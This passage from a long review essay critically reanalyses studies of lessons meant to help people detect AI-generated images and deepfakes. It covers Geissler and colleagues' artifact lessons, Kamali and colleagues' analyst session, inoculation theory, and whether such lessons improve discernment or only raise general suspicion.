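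Geissler and colleagues tested for equivalence, with limits of five percentage points in either direction. For the illustrated lesson, the interval ran from 1.3 points better than the control group to 9.2 points worse. The lesson might therefore have done no harm, or nearly twice as much harm as the researchers had decided would matter. For the text lesson, the interval ran from 4.0 points better to 5.9 points worse, which is also inconclusive.

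Geissler and colleagues also call these results inconclusive, but they still count their hypothesis of no added skepticism as supported because no test showed a loss of trust. This treats a lack of evidence for harm as evidence of no harm, which is the error that equivalence tests are meant to prevent.

One lesson, the explanation of how generators work, does meet the five-point standard, because its interval ran from 4.7 points better to 4.7 points worse. Yet the paper lists it as undecided like the others. The researchers may have entered the limit as 0.05 instead of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. This lesson didn't help people catch fakes either.

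The researchers also repeated the analysis with images that participants had seen before, which they had originally left out. The estimated loss from the illustrated lesson was then 0.2 to 7.5 points, a range that excludes zero. But the test statistics imply about twice as many participants as the study had, so this interval is probably too narrow.

A more decisive test would need more people or more real photographs per person. Each person judged only five real photographs, so one mistake changed their score by 20 points. With the same equivalence limits and equally variable scores, the study would have needed roughly 450 people per lesson, instead of about 185, to have a good chance of showing equivalence.

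Geissler and colleagues chose to treat differences within five points as negligible, but whether that limit is sensible depends on how common fakes are. In an imaginary feed of 1,000 images, 10 of them fake, a person with the control group's scores would catch about 6 fakes and wrongly doubt 159 real images. Someone with the illustrated group's scores would catch about 7 fakes and wrongly doubt 198 real images. The study's 4-point difference falls within the limit, yet in this feed it would mean 39 more false alarms for about one more fake caught.

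### The replication

The main study was exploratory because the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. They then preregistered a second study and repeated the procedure with the same lessons and images. They recruited 600 people and analyzed data from 561, just over 90 per group.

| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | d′ | Fakes called fake two weeks later |
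|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 16.7% | 1.45 | 68.9% |
| Text | 79.8% | 22.3% | 1.59 | 75.8% |
| Illustrated text | 81.1% | 16.9% | 1.84 | 77.5% |
| Game | 77.7% | 25.2% | 1.43 | 75.1% |
| Practice with feedback | 69.2% | 15.0% | 1.54 | 74.9% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 19.8% | 1.43 | 69.3% |

The illustrated lesson again raised immediate detection by about 13 points, and this time its advantage was still significant after two weeks. Combining the two studies, with more weight on the larger one, gives an advantage of about 6 points at two weeks, roughly half the immediate gain. This is reasonable evidence that people keep some of what they learn, though two weeks is not long and the comparison with the control group was only just significant.

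The pattern changed for real photographs, with the illustrated group now rejecting about as many as the control group and the text group rejecting 5.6 points more. Chance probably explains much of the change, since the interval for each of these differences is at least 13 points wide. When the two studies are combined, both text lessons seem to lower recognition of real photographs by about 2.5 points, with intervals that run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 6. Any loss appears to be small, but it could exceed five points.

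Of the lessons, only the game clearly made people more suspicious. Players caught 9 points more fakes than the control group but also rejected 8.5 points more real photographs, and their d′ was no higher. The game also barely changed d′ in the main study. Every picture in it contained an error, so players may have come to expect that a careful search would always find one. The illustrated lesson also showed only faulty pictures, but it pointed out the errors instead of asking people to find them.

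Geissler and colleagues also asked whether people would share each image on social media. In the main study, people who had no lesson were willing to share 14.7% of the fakes they had recognized, compared with 6.3% for people who had the illustrated lesson. The difference was not statistically significant two weeks later (11.1% and 5.3%). Nor was it significant in the replication, straight after the lesson (5.8% and 2.1%).

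### A half-hour session for analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested 32 intelligence analysts from several US agencies. Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the guide and the study, taught the session, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026). He went through 50 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly, along with the seven real photographs chosen for their ordinary faults. He advised the analysts to check images for anything that generative AI tends to do badly.

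The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 afterwards, which gave 2,544 judgments after some technical problems. Each AI image had a real counterpart with a similar subject and pose, such as a female astronaut, but analysts saw one image at a time. They averaged 27 seconds per image, far longer than most people spend on a picture in a feed.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They attribute most of this to a gain of 14.2 points on real images (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7). The estimated gain of 4 points on AI images was not statistically significant. Groh told Kellogg Insight that recognizing real images is the hardest part, because one artifact can show that an image is fake, but viewers can only judge an image to be real by finding no artifacts.

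These figures appear to come from a misreading of the statistical model. If they were right, the analysts would have learned something quite different from what the public learned.

### How much the analysts improved

The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. Some analysts judged set A before the session and set B after it, while the others did the reverse. This is a good design, because any difference in difficulty between the sets should cancel out when the two groups are averaged. The published model makes it possible to work out each group's accuracy:

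| Images | Analysts who started with set A | Analysts who started with set B | Average gain | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 73% | 68% → 78% | 5.5 points | 9 points |
| Real | 67% → 63% | 61% → 71% | 3 points | 14 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 84% | 77% → 87% | 8 points | 4 points |

The reported gains are the differences between the two groups' improvements. For all images, one group improved by 10 points and the other by 1, giving a reported gain of 9. But both groups had the same lesson, so this difference mostly reflects how much easier set A was and can't measure the lesson's effect. Analysts who started with the harder set B finished on easier images and seemed to improve a lot, while those who saw the sets in the opposite order seemed to learn almost nothing.

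Averaging the improvements on AI and real images removes this problem and gives an overall gain of about 5.5 points (approximate interval 2 to 9). The gain was about 8 points on AI images (3 to 13) and about 3 points on real images (−4 to 10). The lesson still seems to have worked, but it mainly helped analysts catch fakes. It is uncertain whether it helped with real photographs.

Other results in the same paper agree with the smaller figures. Kamali and colleagues divided the analysts into three roughly equal groups by their experience in digital forensics, and these groups improved by 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points. The average of those gains is 5.5 points, not 9.

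In the researchers' signal detection analysis, which averaged over the two orders, d′ rose by 0.36 and the criterion moved by 0.12 towards "AI-generated", a shift small enough to be chance. If the analysts had mostly learned to accept real photographs, the criterion should have moved towards "real".

The result for portraits is the clearest sign of a problem. Analysts judged 69.3% of portraits correctly before the session, so the reported gain of 39.8 points would put their accuracy afterward at 109%, above the maximum of 100%.

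Two further features of the study might have inflated the improvement a little. No group took both tests without the lesson, so practice could have contributed, though practice alone had almost no effect in the experiments by Geissler and colleagues and by Rehman and colleagues. Five of the test images had also appeared in the lesson, but they accounted for only about one in 20 judgments. Even if every analyst recognized them, they would have added no more than a point or two.

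### Experience and types of image

Analysts without forensic experience started at 62.7% and gained the most. Those with less than a year's experience started at 74.5%, and those with more than a year's at 73.9%. The lesson may be most useful to beginners because they have more to learn, or some of them may have been unlucky on the first test. With only about ten analysts in each group, the study is too small to separate these explanations.

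The pattern was different for experience with AI tools. People who used them frequently gained 7.2 points, occasional users 6.0 and rare users 2.9. Before the lesson, daily users called 18.5% of real images fake, compared with 40.5% for people who rarely used the tools. These figures fit Groh's advice to experiment with generators to learn their limitations, but they don't show that it works, because the groups were again tiny and the frequent users had chosen to use the tools.

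Kamali and colleagues found their largest gain on portraits and estimated nonsignificant losses of 11.6 points on full-body images and 5.2 on posed groups. These figures come from the same difference between groups, so they can't be taken as effects of the lesson. But the researchers also compared how trained and untrained analysts judged each individual image, which avoids the problem, and the biggest improvements were again mostly on portraits. The lesson therefore probably did help most with portraits, though these figures don't show by how much.

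Their explanation is plausible. Before the session, analysts relied heavily on hands and body proportions, which a close-up often leaves out. The session taught them to notice waxy skin and inconsistent detail, which are easier to see when a face fills the picture.

The analysts' written comments changed in a similar way. The share that mentioned anatomy fell from 58% before the session to 44% after it, while the share that mentioned style rose from 13% to 20%. Comments also became more specific, moving from "something looks off" to chair seats that levitate and doors that open onto empty space. But mentions of physics fell from 20% to 7%, even though the session covered shadows and reflections. These changes are only suggestive, because the analysts wrote less than half as many comments after the session and a language model sorted them.

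### Whether the analysts' lesson was better for real photographs

With the corrected figures, the two studies look much more alike. The analysts caught about 8 percentage points more of the fakes, and members of the public who took the illustrated lesson caught about 13 points more. On real photographs, the analysts' results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a moderate gain, and the public's with anything from a moderate loss to a tiny gain. The rise in d′ was 0.36 for the analysts and roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for the public. Chance could account for the remaining difference, but there are also reasons why the analysts' session might have been better at keeping people from mistaking real photographs for fakes.

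Its use of real examples is the most convincing one. The 2024 guide warns that real photographs sometimes contain what look like artifacts, and Groh demonstrated this, but the illustrated online lesson showed only fakes. Lessons on faces that left out real examples have made people more suspicious of real faces. In both of Geissler and colleagues' studies, the group that practiced on a mix of real and fake images rejected the fewest real photographs. But its rejection rate was less than two points below the control group's in each study, and the two groups caught about the same share of fakes.

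Kamali and colleagues favor a different explanation, that 50 images from three generators gave the analysts a fuller picture of what AI does badly than five images could. That is reasonable, but the analysts also had half an hour of live teaching. If variety was responsible, a shorter lesson with the same range of generators should work nearly as well, and nobody has tested one. The teaching itself might also matter, since Groh is an expert on the subject and a colleague using the same slides might get a weaker result.

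The analysts' profession is a less likely reason. Before the session, they did no better than members of the public had done on a larger set that included the same images. Their work depends on such judgments, so they might have followed the lesson more closely than paid online volunteers would, but the study did not measure this.

An experiment could settle most of these questions by giving two similar groups the illustrated lesson and including a few real photographs with misleading faults in only one group's version. The teacher, the time and the number of fakes would be the same for both groups, so the difference in their results would show what the photographs contribute.

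### Only generators of the same period

Geissler and colleagues' study contains some evidence that the lessons carry over from one generator to another. Four of the five pictures in the illustrated lesson came from DALL-E 3, but one of the two test sets consisted of five pictures from another tool, DreamStudio, and five that had spread online. The illustrated lesson raised detection by about 14 points on this set, slightly more than on the other.

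But all these pictures date from 2024 or earlier, as do the generators in the analysts' study. Neither team tested people on fakes from generators newer than those in the lesson. Geissler and colleagues argue that skills such as close visual analysis will remain useful as the flaws diminish, because they aren't tied to one technique. This may be true of checking whether an object could work or whether a scene is likely. The argument is less convincing for the hints about fingers and lettering, because newer generators make those errors much less often.

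Guo and colleagues found that images from more advanced models aren't necessarily harder to detect, at least for faces, so people might not do worse on newer fakes. But the team's general lesson hardly improved accuracy on GPT-5 faces. A lesson could similarly stop helping with pictures from 2026, even if people still recognized many of them as fake without it. Both teams have made their study materials public, so other researchers could repeat the tests with newer images.

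## Inoculation against deepfakes

Lessons on fingers, lettering and shadows can only cover flaws that teachers already know about. Inoculation is meant to help people resist manipulations they have never seen by showing them a weakened, explained example of one. But the idea comes from experiments on arguments, in which rejecting everything counted as success.

### Where the idea came from

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these beliefs were fragile because people had never heard anyone attack them, and he compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment. Giving them more reasons for the belief did little to protect it, perhaps because they thought the point too obvious to need defending. Mentioning some counterarguments and refuting them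 in detail before a stronger attack came worked better.

According to inoculation theory, people must first feel threatened by realizing that somebody could change their mind. This motivates them to defend themselves. The example attack must be strong enough to provoke a defense but too weak to persuade them. The refutation then gives them a reply and shows that such attacks can be answered.

Papageorgis and McGuire then found that refuting some counterarguments also protected a belief against others. People who discover that a belief is vulnerable may prepare their own replies. They may also be less impressed by later attacks after seeing a few fail.

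That kind of general resistance is useful if every attack is misleading. McGuire measured whether people kept their belief, so someone who dismissed all counterarguments, good or bad, counted as well protected. That measure does not work for videos, because someone who dismisses them all also rejects the real ones.

### A manipulation's purpose and a video's flaws

Recent inoculation campaigns mostly teach people about manipulation techniques instead of defending a single belief. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes five short animated videos that researchers worked on with Google Jigsaw. Each video is about one technique, such as using very emotional language to provoke outrage. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* describes how researchers ran such videos as YouTube ads, then tested within 24 hours whether viewers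 could recognize the technique.

These videos teach people how a message is meant to influence them, whereas artifact lessons teach them the errors generators make in pictures. If a deepfake showed a famous banker urging viewers to move their savings today, someone who had learned about purposes might notice the pressure to act quickly, while someone who had learned about artifacts might check whether the lips match the words. A better generator can fix the lips, but the scammer still has to ask for the money, so knowledge of purposes should stay useful for longer.

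Recognizing a manipulation technique can't establish whether a video is authentic. Real politicians also use emotional language, and some deepfakes are harmless jokes. Other manipulation doesn't require synthetic media. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* included a lesson on decontextualization, or presenting material out of its original context. Genuine footage of an old flood posted as today's news, for example, has no artifacts to find. The 50-second versions of that lesson and two others made people better at telling manipulative content from other content. The 20-second versions mostly did not, although people did get better at naming the techniques.

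Researchers also have to check how people judge honest material after these lessons. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people. All three helped people detect manipulative content without changing their views of other content, but only the video about polarization clearly improved their ability to tell the two apart. That ability is calculated as the difference between two measurements and carries the uncertainty of both, so a clear gain in detecting manipulative content can become unclear in the comparison.

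### One more video in ten

*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* reports a preregistered experiment with 297 people. One group watched a video that warned them deepfakes might manipulate them, then showed and refuted weakened examples of deepfake misinformation. The other group had a control lesson. Everyone then classified ten videos as real or deepfaked. The researchers knew of no earlier test of inoculation against deepfakes, although *The Effect of Media Literacy on Misinformation and Deep Fake Video Detection* (2023) also drew on inoculation theory.

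The inoculated group was more accurate, with an effect size of Cohen's d = 0.625. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Unlike the similarly named sensitivity measure d′, it doesn't separate skill at detecting deepfakes from general suspicion.

The published 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 1.32, doesn't fit the effect size of d = 0.625. Its midpoint is about 0.97. For two groups of about 150 people, the interval should run from roughly 0.39 to 0.86.

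The printed interval is probably for the raw difference in scores. If inoculated people classified 0.97 more videos correctly out of ten, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.32, then d for a study of this size would be about 0.62, which matches the published value. If so, inoculation helped people get about one more video in ten right, which is a worthwhile gain from a single lesson and about the same size as the gain Nightingale and Farid found with synthetic faces.

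The same figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 videos. Luck alone would produce that much variation among equally skilled people on a ten-item test, so a longer test would give a larger d for the same improvement. With 40 videos, a ten-point gain could give a d of about 1.25. The extra videos people got right are therefore easier to compare with other studies' results than the effect size is.

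Accuracy here combines real and fake videos, so how to interpret the gain depends on how many of the ten videos were real. If five were real, people could not have raised their average score just by answering "deepfaked" more often. If only two were real, they could have gained the whole ten points by answering "deepfaked" about 17 percentage points more often for both kinds of video.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* describes an unbalanced test in which 94 people judged 25 deepfakes and only four real videos. Media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. But a person who called every video fake would have scored 86%, and people could have gained 24 points without getting better at telling real videos from fake ones, by answering "fake" about 33 percentage points more often.

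### Motivation and perceived ability

In the 297-person study, people were more motivated to resist deepfakes and felt better able to recognize them after watching the inoculation video. A mediation analysis suggested that the inoculation helped people classify the videos by making them feel more capable. People who expect to succeed might search more carefully instead of giving up and guessing.

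The analysis can't establish that order of events. The researchers randomly assigned the lesson but could not randomly assign how capable people felt afterward. Those who learned the most might also have felt the most capable, so the feeling could accompany better scores without causing them. Confidence is often a poor guide to this kind of skill. In Bray and colleagues' experiment, confident participants were no more accurate than the rest.

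Still, the result is interesting because McGuire's theory treats motivation as central. Motivation rose in this experiment, but the researchers attributed the effect to perceived ability. Perhaps the threat mattered less than watching someone analyze a deepfake, much as in an ordinary artifact lesson. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* similarly reports that, for other misinformation, remembering the lesson matters more over time than renewed motivation.

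This makes it harder to predict whether the skill would transfer. A stronger motive to check could apply to videos from any generator, but if people mainly learned to spot the flaws in particular examples, the lesson could become outdated as those flaws disappear.

### Experiments that show only fakes

Inoculation can also change whether people believe a deepfake when they aren't asked to judge if it is real. In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) gave people a text warning, an interactive game or no inoculation. Each person then saw a deepfake of Joe Biden or Donald Trump that either matched or contradicted their political views.

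Inoculated people found the deepfakes less credible and were more aware of deepfakes. They were also more inclined to look for further information and to debunk what they had seen. The title of Zhang's article for The Conversation, *'Inoculation' helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* (2026), goes further than these results, because spotting deepfakes requires telling them from real videos, and all six groups in the experiment saw a deepfake.

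Suppose inoculation lowers a fake video's average credibility rating from 4 to 3 on a seven-point scale. If the rating for an authentic video of the same politician stays at 5, people have become better at telling the two apart. If it falls to 4, the gap is unchanged and people believe less of what they see. Zhang and colleagues' design would give the same result in both cases.

The intention to debunk is just as ambiguous, because debunking is useful when a video is fake but may mislead other people when the footage is genuine. Looking for more information is a better sign because it can correct both belief in a fake and doubt about genuine footage, as it corrected a mistake when Network Rail checked its bridge. These were intentions, though, and people don't always do the checking they say they will.

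Inoculation against deepfakes may encourage general disbelief. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper about Sudan, supports prebunking against deepfakes but notes a criticism that inoculation games made people more skeptical and uncertain in general rather than better able to distinguish truth from disinformation. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that even without any teaching, a warning that at least one of five videos was a deepfake led nearly half of participants to select more than one, although only one was fake.

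*Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (von Sikorski and Hameleers, 2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 24 experiments by Kang and Valadez, which found that media literacy lowered both the credibility of deepfakes and people's willingness to share them. These results don't show how media literacy affected belief in real videos, and adding more studies that measure only responses to fakes wouldn't fill that gap.

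Zhang and colleagues also found that people agreed more with the disinformation in a deepfake when it went against their own political attitudes, even though people usually resist messages they dislike. Von Sikorski and Hameleers explain this result by saying that the deepfakes misrepresented the other side's position and people readily believed the misrepresentation. Someone who already thinks badly of a politician may readily believe that the politician said something extreme.

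A less credible video can still do damage. In another experiment that von Sikorski and Hameleers describe, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed people one of three manipulated videos of a politician. Viewers rated all three low in credibility, but the deepfake gave some of them false beliefs and lowered their opinion of the politician. An inoculation that teaches people to doubt the footage may also need to correct the claim it makes.

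### Warnings, tips and a week's delay

McGuire's method presented the threat and the refutation together. Huang and Hu (2025) partly separated them in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*. They gave US residents a warning about deepfakes, tips on how to identify them, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. In this study, "technique tips" means methods of detection, not the persuasive techniques that the YouTube campaigns taught.

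The tips improved detection. They also raised people's belief in their own ability and how well they thought they understood AI (their perceived AI literacy). Video raised perceived literacy the most, but this does not show that it taught the most. As the title suggests, telling people to watch out was not enough. Geissler and colleagues found similar results for images, where people improved when somebody named the errors but not when they only practiced.

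Huang and Hu retested the participants one week later and found that detection accuracy had stayed high "across the board". This is encouraging but doesn't show that the tips kept their advantage. If people who had only received a warning were also doing well by then, the gap between the groups could have narrowed without anyone getting worse. In Geissler and colleagues' studies, the illustrated lesson's lead over no lesson roughly halved in two weeks. People who remembered only that deepfakes are common could also still catch many fakes by distrusting everything.

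Perceived AI literacy and belief in one's own ability fell in some of Huang and Hu's groups during the same week. Accuracy apparently held up, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that feeling capable makes people accurate. Confidence may help people learn from the lesson but matter less once they know what to look for, or it may have been only a by-product of the lesson.

### Short lessons tested with authentic material

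In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) asked 1,361 people in Switzerland to distinguish high-quality deepfakes from real videos in ten-second clips. A brief literacy lesson had no direct effect on how well they did. With that many participants, the experiment should easily have detected an effect as large as the one in the 297-person study, so low statistical power probably doesn't explain the difference.

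The lessons and the videos differed, however. Brief advice may have less effect than watching someone analyze an example, and high-quality deepfakes have fewer flaws to look for. Vogler and colleagues also found that the lesson helped people more if they had prior experience with deepfakes or higher media literacy. If that pattern holds elsewhere, short lessons may be less effective for the people who need help most.

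One result for still images is more positive. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* compared tips on spotting AI images with general tips on misinformation and with no tips. Both kinds of tip lowered belief in misinformation that used AI images, but the specific tips lowered it more. The specific tips also improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones more than the general tips did, so their benefit did not come only from general disbelief. Belief in true headlines might still have fallen somewhat.

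In *Information priming for resilience*, Liu and Ho (2026) first tested 28 students, then gave them a news article about deepfakes, a text with detection strategies or a video introduction to deepfakes. The students next judged two manipulated and two authentic items each for text, images and video. Liu and Ho concluded that the video introduction worked better than the text, especially for multimedia.

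That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment can support. Each group had only about nine students, and there was no delayed test. Liu and Ho also acknowledge that they relied on reaction times and self-reports. Students spent less time on fake photographs in the later test, averaging 7.2 seconds instead of 11.4, but they might have become more skilled, less careful, or just used to the task.

The students' comments are more informative. Some who had read the text remembered its advice to use fact-checking tools and consider who had uploaded an item. One who had watched the video planned to look closely at the areas where deepfakes often go wrong and to treat "subtle inconsistencies as red flags", though this student also mentioned specialized verification. Checking the uploader can help people identify a flawless fake or confirm that an odd-looking video is real, but they can't do this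 in a test that shows clips without their sources.

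## How long inoculation against misinformation lasts

Huang and Hu followed people for one week after their lessons on deepfakes. Researchers who study inoculation against misleading text and rhetoric have followed people for a month, and in one case five months. They have also argued about whether inoculation helps people judge news better or only makes them distrust it. Experiments that show people only deepfakes can't settle that question.

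### Three kinds of lesson over a month

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans.

The first used a text about climate change. Participants read an inoculation message and then, immediately or about 8 or 29 days later, saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused warming. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. People who saw only the petition lowered their estimate by about 5 points. People who read the inoculation message immediately before the petition raised their estimate by about 7 points.

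The second experiment used Bad News, a browser game in which players pose as creators of fake news and win followers with six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Players then rated the reliability of misleading posts.

The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language. Participants rated how manipulative they found ten social media posts. Each news story had a manipulative and a neutral version, so the researchers could measure how well people told the two apart.

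The table gives each lesson's effect compared with no lesson, as Cohen's d. The video figures come from the last experiment, which used a 30-second version.

| Lesson | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

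The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. The game seems to have lost more than two-thirds of its effect in nine days, but this estimate is rough. The experiment had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, and the true effect at nine days could have been anywhere from zero to 0.5.

The text's effect may have lasted longer because people had less to remember. The text and the test dealt with the same single claim. The inoculation message also told people about the scientific consensus, so some may have remembered the answer. Bad News players had to recognize several techniques in posts about other subjects, which is closer to what general resistance requires. Maertens and colleagues mention an earlier study by Basol and colleagues in which the effect of text faded faster than that of a game when both taught techniques.

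The results for video seem to conflict. In the last experiment, people who watched the video once still had 78% of the original effect after 29 days. But Maertens and colleagues write that the effects of video lost significance within two weeks without a booster. They suggest that taking a test can act as a booster. Everyone in the last experiment rated posts straight after the video, which gave them practice in using what they had just learned. In the first video experiment, different people took the immediate and delayed tests, so those tested later had not had that practice.

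### Remembering the lesson

McGuire emphasized the motivation to defend a belief. Some later researchers expected inoculation to grow stronger for a few days as people thought of counterarguments. Maertens and colleagues found that it weakened instead, fastest at first, much as other memories fade. They propose that the effect fades because people forget the lesson, and that a reminder restores it. Motivation matters mainly because motivated people remember more.

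To test this, the researchers gave participants a 12-question quiz about the lesson. People who remembered more also resisted misinformation better. Participants who reread the climate message after eight days scored more than one question higher at 29 days than those who had read it once, but they were no more motivated. Their advantage on the climate question also looked larger than that of people who had read the message once, but the difference could be due to chance.

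The last video experiment was designed to separate memory from motivation. Nine days after the first video, participants watched either the same video again, a warning about manipulation that taught nothing new, a reminder of the lesson without the warning, or an unrelated video. The table shows how each booster changed quiz scores compared with the unrelated video. It also shows, in points on the rating scale, how much better each group distinguished manipulative from neutral posts than people who never had the lesson.

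| Second video | Gain in quiz score | Advantage at 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | – | 0.34 |
| Warning only | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.38 |
| Same video again | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Reminder of the lesson | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The reminder nearly doubled the advantage, while the warning made little difference, as the memory account predicts. But watching the same video again hardly improved people's judgments, even though it improved their memory at least as much as the reminder did. The short Bad News booster also raised quiz scores without a clear effect on ratings. Remembering facts about a lesson therefore doesn't seem to be enough. Perhaps a new explanation makes people think about how to use the lesson, whereas a repeat mostly feels familiar.

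The link between memory and resistance is also partly correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the boosters but not how much people remembered, and attentive people may do better both on the memory quiz and at judging the posts.

Almost half of the participants due for the 29-day test in the text and game experiments dropped out before taking it, as did 60% in the last video experiment. Dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so the comparisons are probably still fair, but they describe only people who return. Those who finished the last video experiment were 53 years old on average, compared with 46 in the other two video experiments. If people who return are also more conscientious, most people may forget faster. Dropout also makes the 78% figure uncertain, because it compares the 5,703 people who took the first test with the 2,220 who finished.

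### Ads on YouTube and Instagram

Unlike those participants, the viewers in the YouTube ad test (Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) were not paid or rewarded to pay attention. Within 24 hours, those who had seen an inoculation video were about 5 to 10% better at recognizing its technique, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026). This is useful evidence that a short ad can teach viewers something, but it covers only one day.

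Van der Linden and colleagues tested people after a much longer delay. In February 2025, they showed a 19-second ad about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the UK, aged 18 to 34. The ad's example was a made-up headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, users saw another invented headline and chose whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered after watching at least half the ad, 59.6% chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of 403 people in the control group. Five months later, 66.4% of 244 people in the ad group and 44.0% of 432 in the control group chose correctly, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 21 in the first test.

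Taken at face value, this means that the effect of a 19-second ad did not fade at all in five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that this is because a single technique is easy to remember. But the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers assigned people by birth month, which is close to random, then kept only the 12% of the ad group who had watched at least half of the ad. They applied no such filter to the control group. Young people who watch ten seconds about manipulation may already know more about it than those who scroll past, and a difference that existed before the ad would not be expected to fade.

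Low response rates add to this problem. Only 0.85% of the users who had watched the ad and 0.34% of the control group answered the first poll. The follow-up probably reached mostly different people, so the first poll is unlikely to have served as a booster, but the original selection problem remains.

The poll also had no neutral headline. It could show that people had learned to call a frightening headline fearmongering, but not whether they would say the same of an accurate report about a real danger.

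People may also fail to use what they know when nobody prompts them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed that stopped partway to show either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. When the feed contained real tweets, the video about manipulation had essentially no effect on what people liked or shared. It also didn't reduce sharing of emotionally manipulative posts when the feed contained invented posts that used five different techniques. It reduced that sharing only when every post was either an example of emotional manipulation or its neutral counterpart, and the effect was small (d = 0.16).

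These experiments had no delay, so forgetting can't explain the result. The real tweets are a debatable test, since people can use emotional language without manipulating anyone, and sharing such a tweet isn't a mistake. The result from the feed with five techniques is more worrying, because that feed contained posts that experts had written as clear examples of what the video taught.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

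Inoculation researchers often measured success by how unreliable people found false news. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) also included ratings of true news when they reanalyzed data from five papers on two similar games, Bad News and Go Viral! (which is about COVID-19).

Players had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so the analysis did not need the bell curves that d′ requires. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each point on the scale in turn as the cutoff for calling a headline true, and calculated the shares of true and false headlines that passed. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. This area equals the chance that a player rates a random true headline as more reliable than a random false one, counting ties as half.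 It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment.

They measured bias separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher value means a stronger tendency to rate all headlines as unreliable. The table shows some of their results.

| Group | Discrimination, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 players | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
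| Bad News, 58 players | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 1,771 players | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| Control group, 102 people | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |

Bias rose clearly in all four groups of players, while discrimination rose a little or not at all. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly made people more suspicious of all news. The largest study found a significant gain in discrimination, but its true headlines were about major news events and already had ratings near the top of the scale. People who knew that those events had happened would keep rating the headlines as true however suspicious they became, so only the ratings of false headlines could fall much.

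Inoculation researchers replied in two ways, the first of which was to add feedback exercises to the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), people played Bad News and then practiced rating headlines, learning after each one whether they were right and which technique, if any, the headline used. A week later, they were better at identifying both true and false news than people who had only played. Surveys built into Bad News and a similar game suggested that feedback helped mainly with true news, which suspicious players can mistake for false. Geissler and colleagues found no benefit from ten rounds of feedback on AI images, but their participants received no explanation of their errors.

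The other reply was to analyze more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in the meta-analysis came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the experiments share a flaw, the large amount of data doesn't remove it. His example is false news with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. People could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging what they see online. He still considers inoculation more likely to work than he did before the meta-analysis.

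Iyengar and colleagues had found the clearest benefit of the Bad News game in a study of 1,002 people in India, whose discrimination between real and fake headlines improved by d = 0.45. But all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set might have been easier to judge. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias didn't change significantly either.

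Easier headlines don't fully explain the difference between the studies, because participants who saw the sets in the original order didn't improve either. The new study makes a gain as large as 0.45 unlikely for these participants, but it was too small to rule out a gain of about 0.1. Each test also had six false headlines but only two true ones.

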